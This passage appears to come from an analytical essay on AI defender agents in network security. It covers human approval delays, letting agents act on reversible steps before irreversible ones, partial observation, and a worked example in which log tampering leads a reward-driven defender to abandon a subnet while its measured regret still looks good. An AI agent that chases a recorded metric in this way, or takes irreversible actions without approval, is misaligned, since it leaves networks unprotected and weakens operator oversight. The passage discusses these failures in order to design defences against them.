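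There is little direct evidence on human approval of agents' actions. Nyberg and colleagues' trial didn't measure it, because people and agents were tested separately. Against the exploratory attacker, the human operators' actions incurred about a fifth of the penalty that the best trained defender's did. This suggests that people could have stopped many needless shutdowns, though only two people faced that attacker. Approval also takes time. The median handover between criminal groups took 22 seconds, so an approval that takes a minute would come too late to prevent at least half of those handovers.

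One way around this is to let the agent take reversible steps immediately and ask before taking irreversible ones. For example, it could disconnect a machine right away but let a person decide whether to rebuild it. This approach requires an undo command, which Nyberg and colleagues' defenders lacked.

### Faster learning from a partial view

Every method that learns in service depends on what the defender can observe. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) states that responders have only limited and partial indicators of compromise, such as log files and alerts. Hicks and colleagues warn against "magic" observations, which a simulator supplies but no real monitoring tool could. On a live network, both the ground truth score and a penalty for every exploit would fall into this category.

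Suppose ten intruders a month enter each of two subnets, and scans find six in each. An intruder then tampers with the logs in the second subnet, so that scans there find only one a month. A defender rewarded for finding intruders will move its scans to the first subnet. A defender that averages its results over 30 days will move them within about a month. One that averages over a year will take much longer, and will protect the second subnet better in the meantime. The faster learner still has lower dynamic regret if regret is calculated from recorded finds.

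A change detector would also detect the drop. If it only restarts the learning, the defender relearns from the same bad records. Alerting an operator as well may lead somebody to ask why the second subnet has gone quiet. Inspecting machines at random, regardless of alerts, gives the defender independent evidence. If 4 per cent of the machines on a large network are secretly compromised, thoroughly examining 50 gives an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one.
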